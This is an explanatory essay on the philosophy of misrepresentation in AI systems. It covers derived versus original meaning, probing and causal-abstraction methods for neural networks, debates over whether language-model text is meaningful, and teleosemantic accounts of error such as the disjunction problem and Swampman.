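# Whether AI Systems Can Be Wrong by Their Own Standards

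## What it means for an error to be the system's own

In the philosophy of mind, the problem of misrepresentation is to explain how a physical state, such as a pattern of activity in a brain or a number in a computer, can be mistaken about something. A belief can be false in a way that a falling rock cannot. Philosophers have mostly studied this difference with human and animal minds in view. Artificial systems raise the problem too, with the complication that people build them for human purposes and check their outputs against known answers. When a chatbot names the wrong capital, or an image classifier labels a wolf as a dog, the standard it fails seems to be one that people supplied, such as an answer key, a label or a designer's purpose. Whether anything inside such a system could also be correct or mistaken for the system itself is a separate and disputed question.

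### The basic terms

A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something and can therefore be correct or incorrect. Disciplines differ over what else a state needs to count as one. In *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) start from a state that is inside a biological or artificial agent and has meaning or stands in for something else. They concede that even they may not share a single concept of representation.

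The *content* of a representation is what it represents as being the case, so it determines when the representation is correct. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) explains this using truth conditions, with the thought that Elvis Presley once visited Paris dividing all the ways the world might be into those where he did and those where he did not. Whether a representation is correct therefore depends on both its content and the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a belief that today is sunny. If that state were instead a belief that today is hot, the same weather might make it false.

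A system *misrepresents* something when it represents it incorrectly, which is different from not representing it or from breaking down. A driver who takes a red traffic light for green misrepresents its colour. A driver who never looked at the light has no representation of its colour, and a driver who has fainted has broken down. Many philosophers hold that a state that cannot misrepresent does not represent at all.

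Correlation with the world is not enough to make such failure possible. Heart rate rises with excitement and so carries information about it, but it makes little sense to call a heart rate false. In a better example from Baker and colleagues, a person wearing prism glasses that flip the incoming image reaches left for an object that is on the right. Intuitively, the person's visual system has misrepresented where the object is. Yet its states depend on the scene as reliably as those of someone without the glasses, so a measure of information would be the same for both people and would not reveal the mistake. Something besides correlation must determine what those states are supposed to represent.

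An error is judged against a *norm*, a standard that divides correct from incorrect. The word has no moral sense here. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), a paper on responsibility and language models, counts a system or action as normative insofar as people can assess it against standards or rules, and many such standards are purely descriptive. For example, the function of the pineal gland is to secrete the hormone melatonin. A damaged gland that secretes none still has that function but fails to perform it. Saying so describes the gland and implies no duty for anyone.

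Some norms come from outside the thing they apply to. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, consider an encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things only because people designed it for readers. If its text were loaded into a computer that answers typed questions, the common intuition is that the computer would still be a tool, even if a naive user felt that someone was replying. On this view, its answers would be about Napoleon or Elba only because of the practices of the people who use it. This is *assigned meaning*, which a state has only because a user, designer or researcher interprets it that way. Philosophers call it derived intentionality, using "intentionality" to mean aboutness. *Original meaning*, or original intentionality, is meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

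The reason for believing in original meaning is a regress, which Papineau sets out. An English sentence means what it does because speakers connect it with certain thoughts. If those thoughts got their meaning from further thoughts that interpreted them, the explanation would never end, so some states seem to need meaning in their own right. Dennett and Haugeland think the promising approach is to deny that even human thoughts have a special, underived kind of meaning. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that Dennett's arguments fail to show that thoughts lack such meaning. The debate now includes chatbots, and *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that these models cannot have even the implicit intentions that meaningful words require.

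An error can be real even when people assign the meaning of the symbols involved. An encyclopedia that gives the wrong date for a battle is wrong, and it can mislead a reader. But if there were no authors or readers, it is hard to see how the ink could be wrong about anything.

### How a neural network is trained, and then used

The AI systems discussed here are mostly *neural networks*, especially language models, which produce text. A network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number called a *weight* that sets its strength. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's *activation*. For example, if a unit has weights of 0.5 and −1 and a function that leaves positive sums unchanged, the inputs 6 and 2 give an activation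 of 6 × 0.5 − 2 × 1 = 1. If the inputs change to 8 and 2, the activation becomes 2, while the weights stay the same.

A language model takes in and produces text as *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word. During the first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. The *training loss* measures how far off the model was. For one token it is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that does come next. If the passage runs "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. The training program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. If the model later gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69.

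Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. They then refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct.

The loss measures only how far a model's prediction is from the training target. If a training passage says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that gives "Sydney" a high probability there will have a low loss even though the statement is false.

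When someone types a question into a finished system, the model computes activations and produces tokens one after another. There is normally no target text to compare them with, so no program computes a loss, and the weights stay fixed. Developers may later improve the system by training it further or connecting it to a database of recent facts, but then it is the developers who have noticed the mistakes and acted on them. Within a conversation, the model computes each token from all the text so far, including its own output, so later activations can depend on an earlier mistake. If a deployed model detects its own error, it must therefore do so in its activations or in the text it produces.

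### A thermostat with a lamp beside it

A much simpler machine shows how a device can respond to one kind of discrepancy and be blind to another. An occupant sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. A lamp stands close by and warms the thermostat's sensor to 20, while the air in the room is at 17. The thermostat computes a single quantity, its control error:

control error = set point − reading = 20 − 20 = 0

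The heating therefore stays off. A visitor with a good thermometer can compute something else:

reading error = reading − room temperature = 20 − 17 = 3

The device reacts to the control error. It cannot detect the reading error, because its only information about the room's temperature comes from the sensor that the lamp has warmed.

On a cold day, the thermostat's control error settles at 0 however many degrees the lamp adds to the reading. If *s* is the set point, *T* the room temperature and *b* the degrees the lamp adds, the reading is *T* + *b* and the control error is *s* − (*T* + *b*). The heating runs until that error is 0, which happens when *T* = *s* − *b*. With a set point of 20, the room settles at 17 if the lamp adds 3 degrees and at 15 if it adds 5. Opening a window does not expose the fault either. With the 3-degree lamp, if the room drops to 15, the reading drops to 18, and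 the heating comes on to remove a control error of 2. The room returns to 17, where the control error is again 0.

*Development of FDD-ON* (2026), which sets out a vocabulary of faults in air-conditioning systems, defines sensor bias as a reading that consistently deviates from the true value. It lists separately the actuator that stays stuck at a fixed point whatever signal it receives. A stuck actuator is a breakdown, but it doesn't misrepresent anything. For example, a jammed heating valve leaves the room cold while the thermostat's reading is correct.

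A wrong sensor reading can change a system's decisions without much changing the results. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated a 20-zone building over 30 days. One controller increased the ventilation whenever measured carbon dioxide reached 1000 parts per million, and a second followed the same rule using the true concentration. With ordinary sensor faults, the two disagreed on 2.59% of decisions. When the sensors drifted at eight times the ordinary rate, disagreement rose to 7.00%, yet air quality, energy use and comfort barely differed. The simulated building's parameters did not come from a real one, so the percentages should not be generalized. Saad Saoud could count the wrong decisions only because the simulator stored the true concentration, which the first controller never received.

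### Four questions in place of one

To ask whether the thermostat has made an error is to run together four questions:

1. Is there an error by someone's standard?
2. Do facts about the system fix that standard?
3. Can the system detect the error and use it?
4. Is the standard the system's own?

The thermostat is wrong by the occupant's standard, because the occupant wanted a room at 20 degrees, relied on the thermostat to measure the temperature, and is sitting in a room at 17.

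Facts about the thermostat may not fix that standard. The sensor is at 20 degrees, so 20 is correct as a reading of the sensor's own temperature but 3 degrees too high as a reading of the room. A technician who had put the lamp there to test the sensor would count the reading as correct, while the occupant would count it as wrong, even though the device is physically the same in both cases. If only these people's purposes decide which standard applies, the reading has only assigned meaning. Alternatively, something in a system's make-up or history may decide. The best-known theories of this kind, called teleosemantics, appeal to what a state, or the mechanism that produces or uses it, was selected to do.

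The thermostat detects its control error and acts on it, but only the visitor can detect its reading error. The philosopher Mark Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, holds that representation for the system itself requires "system-detectable error", meaning representational error that the system itself can detect. A second sensor on the far wall, reading 17, would let the thermostat compute a discrepancy of 3 degrees, though not tell which sensor is off. Unless that discrepancy could alter the heating, the thermostat would contain the information without using it. Baker and colleagues draw the same distinction for brains and neural networks, between information that a state carries and information that affects what the system does next.

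Even if an engineer fits the second sensor and the thermostat starts to correct for the lamp, the target of 20 degrees still comes from the occupant. If the occupant turns the dial to 15, the same device in the same room at 17 degrees will leave the heating off. Unlike an encyclopedia that records the date of a battle, the thermostat acts on the set point it stores. It is much harder to say whether storing a standard and acting on it is enough to make the standard a system's own.

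Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. The encyclopedia with the wrong date is wrong by its readers' standard, but nothing about the paper it is printed on seems to set that standard. On the usual biological account, the damaged pineal gland fails by a standard that its evolutionary history sets, whether or not the body registers the failure. A spelling checker detects and corrects misspellings, but its publisher chose the word list it uses. The following sections apply these questions to AI systems in the same order.

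None of the four concerns whether the system is conscious, that is, whether there is anything it is like to be that system. A device could in principle detect and correct its own misreadings without any experience. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) draws a related distinction when it grants that such models can, to a substantial degree, use information appropriately across tasks but denies that they have conscious experience. However, Papineau reports that many philosophers think original meaning comes from consciousness, and on their view a system without experience could have only assigned meaning. Papineau disagrees and thinks that nonconscious states can represent in the fullest sense. If those philosophers are right, the answer about consciousness would constrain the answer about meaning, but someone could still find out whether a system detects its errors and acts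 on them without settling either question.

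## Checking whether a state's meaning is only assigned by observers

Suppose an engineer finds an unlabelled electrical device with two inputs and one output, where each voltage is either high (H) or low (L). She tries all four combinations of inputs and compares the results with three rules. An AND gate gives H only when both inputs are H. An OR gate gives H when at least one input is H. A copier outputs whatever its first input is, regardless of the second.

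| Inputs | Device | AND gate | OR gate | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | H | H | H | H |
| HL | H | L | H | H |
| LH | L | L | H | L |
| LL | L | L | L | L |

The device makes one mistake if we interpret it as an AND gate (on input HL), one if we interpret it as an OR gate (on input LH), and none if we interpret it as a copier.

A working copier would produce these four results, but so would an AND gate whose second input has jammed at H, or an OR gate whose second input has jammed at L. The engineer can't tell from the device's behaviour which of the three it is. If she always chose the rule that fits best, she would never find a faulty device, because some rule will fit whatever a device does.

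The meanings of H and L are open as well. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, point out that the two values in an AND gate's table can stand for any pair of states, such as on and off or bright and dim. Even whether a gate computes AND or OR can depend on the reading. A gate that outputs H only when both inputs are H is an AND gate if H means "true". If H means "false", the same gate is an OR gate, because it outputs "false" only when both inputs are false.

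### Rules, walls and programs

Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 and now works out 68 + 57 for the first time. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", where

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

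All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. If she meant quus, she should now have answered 5. The sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125 the right answer.

It doesn't help to say that she is disposed to answer 125, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry a digit, her dispositions fit some other function perfectly, and she would count as computing that function without error. Kripke thought machines faced the same problem. He held that whether a slipping gear or a melting wire counts as a malfunction depends on the program the designer intended, which we can't learn from the machine alone.

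John Searle went further in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), arguing that a physical process is a computation only relative to someone who interprets it as one. He suggested that, with enough freedom of interpretation, even the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it would have the same structure as the program. If he was right, the states inside a neural network have only the meaning that observers assign to them.

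Arguments like Searle's rely on setting very few requirements for the mapping between a physical system and a program, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. In an influential reply, the philosopher David Chalmers adds the requirement that the system divide into parts whose causal relations match those in the program. A wall does poorly by this standard because, although its molecules may match one run of WordStar, nothing about them corresponds to what would have happened if the user had pressed a different key.

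The two-input device counts as a copier under this kind of test, because changing the first input always changes the output and changing the second never does, whatever anyone thinks the device is for. Searle's conclusion is therefore too strong as a claim about what a system does. But the engineer can't learn from the test what the device is *supposed* to do, because a broken AND gate would get the same result.

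### Attaching words to activations

Researchers who study language models often use a probe to attach words to activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a probe as a separate classifier trained to take activations as input and make a prediction. For example, researchers might label thousands of words in sentences as nouns or verbs, run the model on the sentences, and record its activations at some layer. They then train the probe to predict the labels from the activations. If the probe labels 95% of new words correctly, they may say that the layer encodes parts of speech.

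In this experiment, the word "noun" comes from the labels. If every noun in the collection happened to follow "the" or "a", the researchers could have used the label "follows an article" and trained exactly the same probe. Descriptions of individual features have a similar weakness. A researcher might read the passages that most strongly activate a unit and call it "legal language", but other summaries may fit those passages equally well.

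For the 5% of words that the probe gets wrong, it is also unclear whether the activation misrepresents the word or the probe misreads the activation. A strict notion of information does not help. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's view, a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is a fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that if a state had to carry this kind of information about whatever it represents, misrepresentation would be impossible. Weaker, statistical notions of information allow exceptions but do not determine which exceptions are errors.

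Even a perfect probe does not show that the network uses what the probe can read. Suppose the engineer opens her device and finds a wire that carries the second input to a dead end. A probe on that wire would report the second input correctly every time, yet cutting the wire would not change the output. A powerful probe can also mislead by learning the property itself instead of reading it from the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) recalls a long debate about whether complex probes reveal what a network encodes or merely memorise the answers. Researchers proposed several remedies, such as measuring how much a probe can memorise, but never agreed on one.

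### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out what else a probe's finding would need. Harding divides a system into an upstream part, which turns an input into activations, and a downstream part, which turns those activations into an output. The activations represent some property of the inputs if they meet three conditions:

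- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** An activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

One of the paper's imaginary examples concerns BERT, an early language model, which developers have adapted to judge whether sentences are grammatical. BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room," and a researcher suggests that it judged "waltzes" to be a verb.

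To test for information, the researcher can train a probe to tell nouns from verbs. To test for use, she applies what Harding calls an "ablate" intervention: she removes the information about nouns and verbs from the activations, leaves everything else as unchanged as possible, and sees whether BERT's judgments get worse. To test for misrepresentation, Harding uses "modify" and "correct" interventions, which change how the downstream part interprets the property. The researcher could change the activation for "waltzes" so that the later layers process the word as a noun. If BERT then accepts the sentence, she has evidence that those layers had been processing it as a verb.

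On this account, a representation is incorrect if it leads the downstream part to process an input as though it had a property it lacks. Such processing usually makes the system do worse at its task, and the representation is incorrect because that behaviour is incorrect. Whether a representation is incorrect therefore depends on the task, which Harding stipulates as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. If the task were to pick out every word that can serve as a verb, processing "waltzes" as a verb might not be a mistake. Harding takes the wider idea from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. On Shea's theory, selection or learning can fix a system's task, so a researcher need not choose it.

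*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to Harding's account on the grounds that a general account of representation should not be relative to a task. It also drops the condition about misrepresentation. Harding included that condition because misrepresentation is meant to explain a system's failures, as representation explains its successes. The 2025 paper replies that neither explains anything on its own, so a test for representation can leave misrepresentation out. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes its own requirements, including accuracy and use, calls Harding's misrepresentation condition redundant for its purposes.

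That may be reasonable if the aim is only to find out which states represent. It doesn't help decide whether a system can be mistaken, because a state can meet the conditions of information and use even when it is unsettled what would make the state correct. The thermostat beside the lamp met both conditions whether its reading was supposed to give the temperature of the sensor or of the room.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

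Causal abstraction extends the test for use from a single property to a whole procedure. It tests whether a network's activations work like the steps of a simpler algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of pictures and has to answer yes if the pictures match within both pairs or within neither.

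An obvious algorithm has three steps. It compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then checks whether the two comparisons had the same result. To test whether a network works this way, researchers proceed as follows:

1. They propose a mapping, which says which activations correspond to which step of the algorithm.
2. They run the network on one input, say two circles followed by a star and a moon. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no.
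3. They run it on another input, say a square and a triangle followed by two suns. Now only the second pair matches, so the answer is again no.
4. They repeat the first run, but replace the activations for the second comparison with those from the other run.
5. They check the network's answer against the algorithm's. In the algorithm, both comparisons now have the result "match", so the answer should change to yes.

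The researchers repeat this with many inputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of cases in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The example is demanding because the network output no for both original inputs, so copying either answer would not produce a yes.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate a mapping with a small network they wrote by hand. One unit computes max(0, *x* − *y*) and another computes max(0, *y* − *x*), where *x* and *y* are the numbers for the two pictures in a pair. Inputs of 1 and 1 make both activations 0, while inputs of 1 and 0 make them 1 and 0. The two activations are therefore equal exactly when the pictures match, and the mapping translates "equal activations" as "match".

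Trained networks are rarely organized so neatly. In one that had learned this task, researchers could not find any set of units that corresponded directly to a comparison, but they did find a match when they allowed the mapping to rotate the space of activations. For instance, the result of a comparison might depend on the sum of two activations and not on either one alone. A rotation turns that sum, up to scale, into a single coordinate, which researchers can change before rotating everything back. Such mappings are called *linear* because they only multiply activations by fixed numbers and add the results.

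This method allows for misrepresentation. Suppose a network matches the comparing algorithm almost perfectly, but for one unmatched pair it enters the state it normally enters for matched pairs and gives the wrong answer. We can naturally say that the network has misrepresented the pair as matching.

However, as Geiger and colleagues point out, another algorithm fits the network even better. It differs from the first only in treating that one unmatched pair as matching, so by its standard the network made no error. The engineer had the same choice between a copier that makes no errors and an AND gate that makes one. Intermediate states can misrepresent only if there is a reason to prefer an algorithm that fits slightly less well.

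Geiger and colleagues suggest that the algorithm with one mistake may be simpler, and that simpler algorithms may better predict what the network will do next. Another possible reason they give is that the system containing the network may tend to correct the odd answer. But simplicity is a weaker reason than it looks, because "copy the first input" is at least as simple as AND, and it would still be the wrong description of the two-input device if that device were a jammed AND gate.

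### When every algorithm fits

A more basic worry is that the mapping, rather than the network, may be computing the state that researchers attribute to the network. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes the final answer directly from all four pictures. One part of it also compares the first pair, but no part compares the second pair. A researcher can still infer the second comparison from the other two results: if the first pair matches and the final answer is yes, the second pair must match too. Using a mapping that includes this inference, the researcher will find a "second comparison" in the circuit. To change either comparison by itself under this mapping, however, the researcher has to rewire parts of the circuit rather than just set a value.

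Sutter and colleagues proved that something similar is possible for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, provided that the network meets certain conditions. The possible inputs must form a list, even if an endless one, as pieces of text do. Every layer must keep enough information to distinguish each input from all the others, and must be able to produce every possible output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. If these conditions hold, there is always some mapping under which every swap gives the result that the algorithm predicts.

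This works, roughly, because a layer that preserves the whole input also preserves everything computable from it. A sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and set new activations that make the network give the required answer.

Experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences such as "Ann and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", where the next word should be "Ann". They used small neural networks as non-linear mappings to match the models to an algorithm that checks the order of the names. The match was perfect even for untrained models with random weights. They could also match the algorithm to two small trained models that had never learned the task. In another experiment, on the task with two pairs, the most complex mapping reached over 80% accuracy on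 a network with random weights. An untrained network that cannot do a task is surely not following an algorithm that solves it, so a high score with an unrestricted mapping is poor evidence of what a network represents.

The mappings could not learn everything. When Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm for the two-pair task that first copies one of the pictures, every kind of mapping stayed at about 50% accuracy. They attributed this to the mappings' limited capacity. When they trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another set, its accuracy was low.

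An obvious response is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones, which gave much more informative results. The largest language model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of its training, but a complex mapping scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The linear mapping's accuracy rose roughly as the model's performance did, and came close to perfect only at the end. Restricting the mapping therefore makes it possible to fail the test, which is necessary for a pass to be informative.

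Sutter and colleagues are cautious about this remedy. A linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the language model itself, so even a simple mapping may partly learn the task. More importantly, the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require networks to store information linearly, and small networks that repeat sequences of symbols are known not to. The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers who insist on linear mappings may miss such information, while those who drop the restriction can find almost anything.

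Geiger and colleagues offer a different reason for preferring some mappings. They accept that a strange mapping can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, but say that such a mapping may explain very little. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs. If a child really compares the two pictures in each pair, she should succeed with arrows as well as faces. Geiger and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who used linear mappings to find an algorithm's steps inside models. Finding these steps helped to predict how the models would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

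Testing a mapping on new cases answers Searle better than requiring mappings to be linear, because researchers choose the cases but not whether the mapping works on them. For example, one mapping that had scored well on familiar names failed on unfamiliar ones.

Still, the reply shows only that claims about how a network works are substantive. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings. If certain inputs represent faces, the causal structure can explain why a later state represents "the same expression", but not why the inputs represent faces rather than, say, the voltages that encode them. Nor does predicting what a system will do determine what it ought to do. For example, a jammed AND gate will predictably copy its first input, even though this is a malfunction.

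### False sentences and the systems that produce them

Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot's text has the meaning that readers find in it. The text may seem to avoid the difficulties above, because its words already have meanings in a public language. A reader can say that "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false in English without knowing anything about the states of whoever or whatever produced it.

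Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend the view that text generated by a model can be meaningful even if models have no beliefs or intentions. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because it comes from words that an author wrote about him. To extend this to new sentences, they imagine a program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names drawn at random. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564". They judge that this sentence would be meaningful, and false, even if no one had ever thought of it, because the words inherit their meanings from earlier uses and the program reliably preserves the sentence's grammar.

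By contrast, if the wind happened to form the same sentence in sand, it would mean nothing. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models are more like the program, since they produce intelligible text only because they were trained on it and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

Another defence draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Producers have dealings with the person or thing named, while consumers only pick up the name and the information that goes with it. People today are consumers of the name "Aristotle". A language model might be a consumer of every name it uses, and so depend on people to connect its words to the world. Evans himself thought that a speaker must also intend to take part in the practice, so this defence has to drop that requirement.

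Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a speaker's intentions are essential to what words mean. They imagine a speaker, Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, believes it is a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is actually a cricket bat. Everyone else can see this and takes her to be talking about sports equipment, yet most people would judge her statement false. Her intention seems to have determined what "bat" meant. If a model has no such intention, they argue, nothing determines what "bat" means when the model produces it. Readers give the words what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker chose them.

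Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack these intentions because a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether the text is about caves or cricket. This is true of the token as it enters the network, but later layers combine it with the surrounding words, so the resulting activations can differ between the two cases. Probes and interventions left open whether that difference amounts to representing a mammal in one case and a piece of equipment in the other.

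Hattiangadi and Schoubye's other argument against Lederman and Mahowald is harder to dismiss. Suppose people spoke a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and wrote texts with the same statistical patterns. A model trained on those texts would plausibly have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models respond to patterns that accompany meaning and not to whether text is intelligible. However, a photocopier would also print the same marks whatever the words meant, and they accept that photocopies are usually meaningful. The argument therefore counts more against the idea that a model's internal workings fix what its words mean than against the idea that the words get their meaning from their history.

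Lederman and Mahowald find a different problem with treating models as copying devices. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and invent a new name for that person. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited this reference if no one had used it for him before. One solution is *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well enough. A model that met this standard could intend a new name to refer to someone, and it could also have false beliefs.

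A false output alone would not show that a model had made an error of its own. The name-swapping program has no information about Plato's birth that could be mistaken, and it did what its programmer intended. Even on the interpretationist view, not everything a believer says expresses a belief. Lederman and Mahowald say that beliefs do not explain people's slips of the tongue, for example. Language models also usually choose each token with some randomness. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1, it will name the wrong city as Australia's capital about one time in ten, even though its activations make "Canberra" the more likely answer every time.

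Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion would not rule out internal errors either, unless every representation requires an intention to communicate. A person's visual system can misrepresent where an object is even when the person doesn't intend to communicate anything.

A correct output can also hide mistakes. Suppose the network that compares pairs receives one matched pair and one unmatched pair, but its activations represent the matched pair as unmatched and the unmatched pair as matched. That still gives one match and one mismatch, so the network correctly answers no. Intervening on its activations could reveal two errors that its answer doesn't show, provided there is some reason besides the investigator's own choice to hold the network to the comparing algorithm.

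## Working out from training what a state is supposed to represent

The network's history might supply such a reason. If the engineer with the unlabelled device learned that its manufacturer had built it as an AND gate, she could stop comparing rules and conclude that the second input had jammed. However, a manufacturer's intention is just another standard that people supply. Teleosemantics takes biology as its model and looks for histories that set a standard without anyone intending it. As Coelho Mollo and Millière explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts, by pumping it, helped the animals that had them to survive and reproduce. A heart that doesn't pump has therefore failed. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise doesn't explain why there are still hearts, so a heart that pumped silently would be odd but wouldn't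 have failed.

### Cows, and horses at night

Suppose a calf has an internal state that occurs when it sees a cow and makes it follow the cow. On dark nights, a horse sometimes sets off the same state. The calf seems obviously to have mistaken the horse for a cow, but this doesn't count as a mistake if a state represents whatever causes it. The state would then represent "cow or horse at night", which is accurate when the calf sees a horse at night.

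The same trick removes any error, because we can add whatever caused the state to the list of things it represents. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem* (a disjunction is a statement with an "or" in it). Jerry Fodor, who did most to make it famous, illustrated it with horses and cows in *Psychosemantics* (1987). Counting only the usual causes doesn't solve the problem, because if the calf lived on a farm with one cow and thirty horses, horses at night might set off the state more often than the cow does.

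Dretske first tried to solve the problem by appealing to the period in which a subject learns to use a state. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, he held that the state represents whatever it carries information about at the end of that period. A child might learn to recognise cows while a parent corrects her, until one of her mental states occurs only when a cow is present. If a horse triggers that state a year later, she has made a mistake, because the lessons had already settled that it represents cows.

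Fodor objected that a horse at night would have set off the state during the lessons too, if the parent had shown her one. So the state never carried the information that a cow was present, only that there was either a cow or a horse at night. It is also unclear when such lessons end, since people correct each other all their lives.

Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), looks instead at what an animal does with its states. Earlier calves that followed cows got milk and protection, and those that followed horses got neither. The mechanism has survived because there was sometimes a cow to follow. Horses at night also caused the state, but they didn't help the mechanism survive. On an account like Millikan's, the state is therefore supposed to occur when there is a cow, and a calf that follows a horse has misrepresented it.

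A mechanism can have the function of indicating something even if it is wrong most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention prey animals that often react to predators that aren't there. If an animal flees from nine harmless rustles for every predator, its alarm state still has the function of indicating predators, because fleeing from real predators kept its ancestors alive.

Selection doesn't always settle what a state represents. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its pond are usually flies. Millikan takes the frog's state to represent food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it caught food. Karen Neander takes it to represent something small, dark and moving, because responding to such things is how the frog's visual system does its job. If an experimenter rolls a pellet past the frog and the frog snaps, it is mistaken on Millikan's view but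 not on Neander's. Coelho Mollo and Millière think worries about such disagreements are misguided once philosophers treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That may be right if the aim is to explain why frogs snap, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a particular snap was an error.

### How learning puts an indicator in charge

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske gave learning a larger part. He called a state an indicator of some condition if, in the animal's normal surroundings, the state occurs only when the condition holds. An animal can have many indicators that do nothing in particular, and learning can put one of them in charge of a movement. For example, a young jay might learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which are poisonous:

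1. Some state in the jay's visual system already indicates monarchs, but it doesn't make the bird avoid them.
2. The jay eats a monarch and vomits.
3. The jay's brain changes, so that the visual state now makes it turn away.
4. The state has now acquired the function of indicating monarchs, because it came to control the bird's behaviour on account of having indicated them.

If the jay later turns away from a harmless lookalike, its state misrepresents the lookalike as a monarch.

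The jay turns away now because the butterfly is in front of it, which Dretske called a triggering cause. The jay's past illness is what he called a structuring cause, and it explains why seeing such a butterfly makes the jay turn away rather than peck. Dretske thought that meaning helps to explain behaviour only through structuring causes.

By this reasoning, most machines have no thoughts that explain what they do. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the temperature changes and switches the heating on, but it controls the heating only because an engineer knew how it bends. Dretske concluded that a machine's states can explain its behaviour through what they mean only if the machine learns. What the states indicate, rather than what a designer knew about them, must explain why they came to control its output. He treated instinct similarly, because natural selection explains why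 animals with certain wiring exist but not why a state in one particular animal came to control its movements. Millikan, by contrast, counts both natural selection and learning as sources of function.

### Swampman

If functions depend on history, two physically identical things can differ in what they represent. Donald Davidson described an extreme case in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroying Davidson's body nearby and, by coincidence, rearranging the tree's molecules into an exact replica of him. The replica walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson thought that this "Swampman" would mean nothing by his words. Many people find that hard to believe, which is a problem for teleosemantics because it implies that Swampman has no beliefs and that even his heart has no function.

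Defenders of teleosemantics have mostly accepted these results and tried to show they are harmless. Papineau compares the theory to the discovery that water is H2O. Someone can imagine a clear, drinkable liquid made of something else, but that doesn't cast doubt on what actual water is made of. We may likewise learn little about what beliefs actually are by imagining a replica.

Dretske replied by imagining that lightning turns a heap of scrap into a replica of a car. A pointer on its dashboard stays still as the tank empties. In an ordinary car, we would say the fuel gauge was broken. In the replica, the pointer never acquired the function of showing the fuel level, so it is hard to see what it is failing to do. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants Swampman to be capable of mistakes from his first moment.

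Another response defines function without reference to history. Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is whatever it now contributes to some capacity of the whole system, so Swampman's heart would have the function of pumping straight away. But a system has many capacities, and on this view someone has to choose which of them to explain. A broken AND gate that just copies its first input, for example, counts as malfunctioning only if the chosen capacity is computing AND rather than copying.

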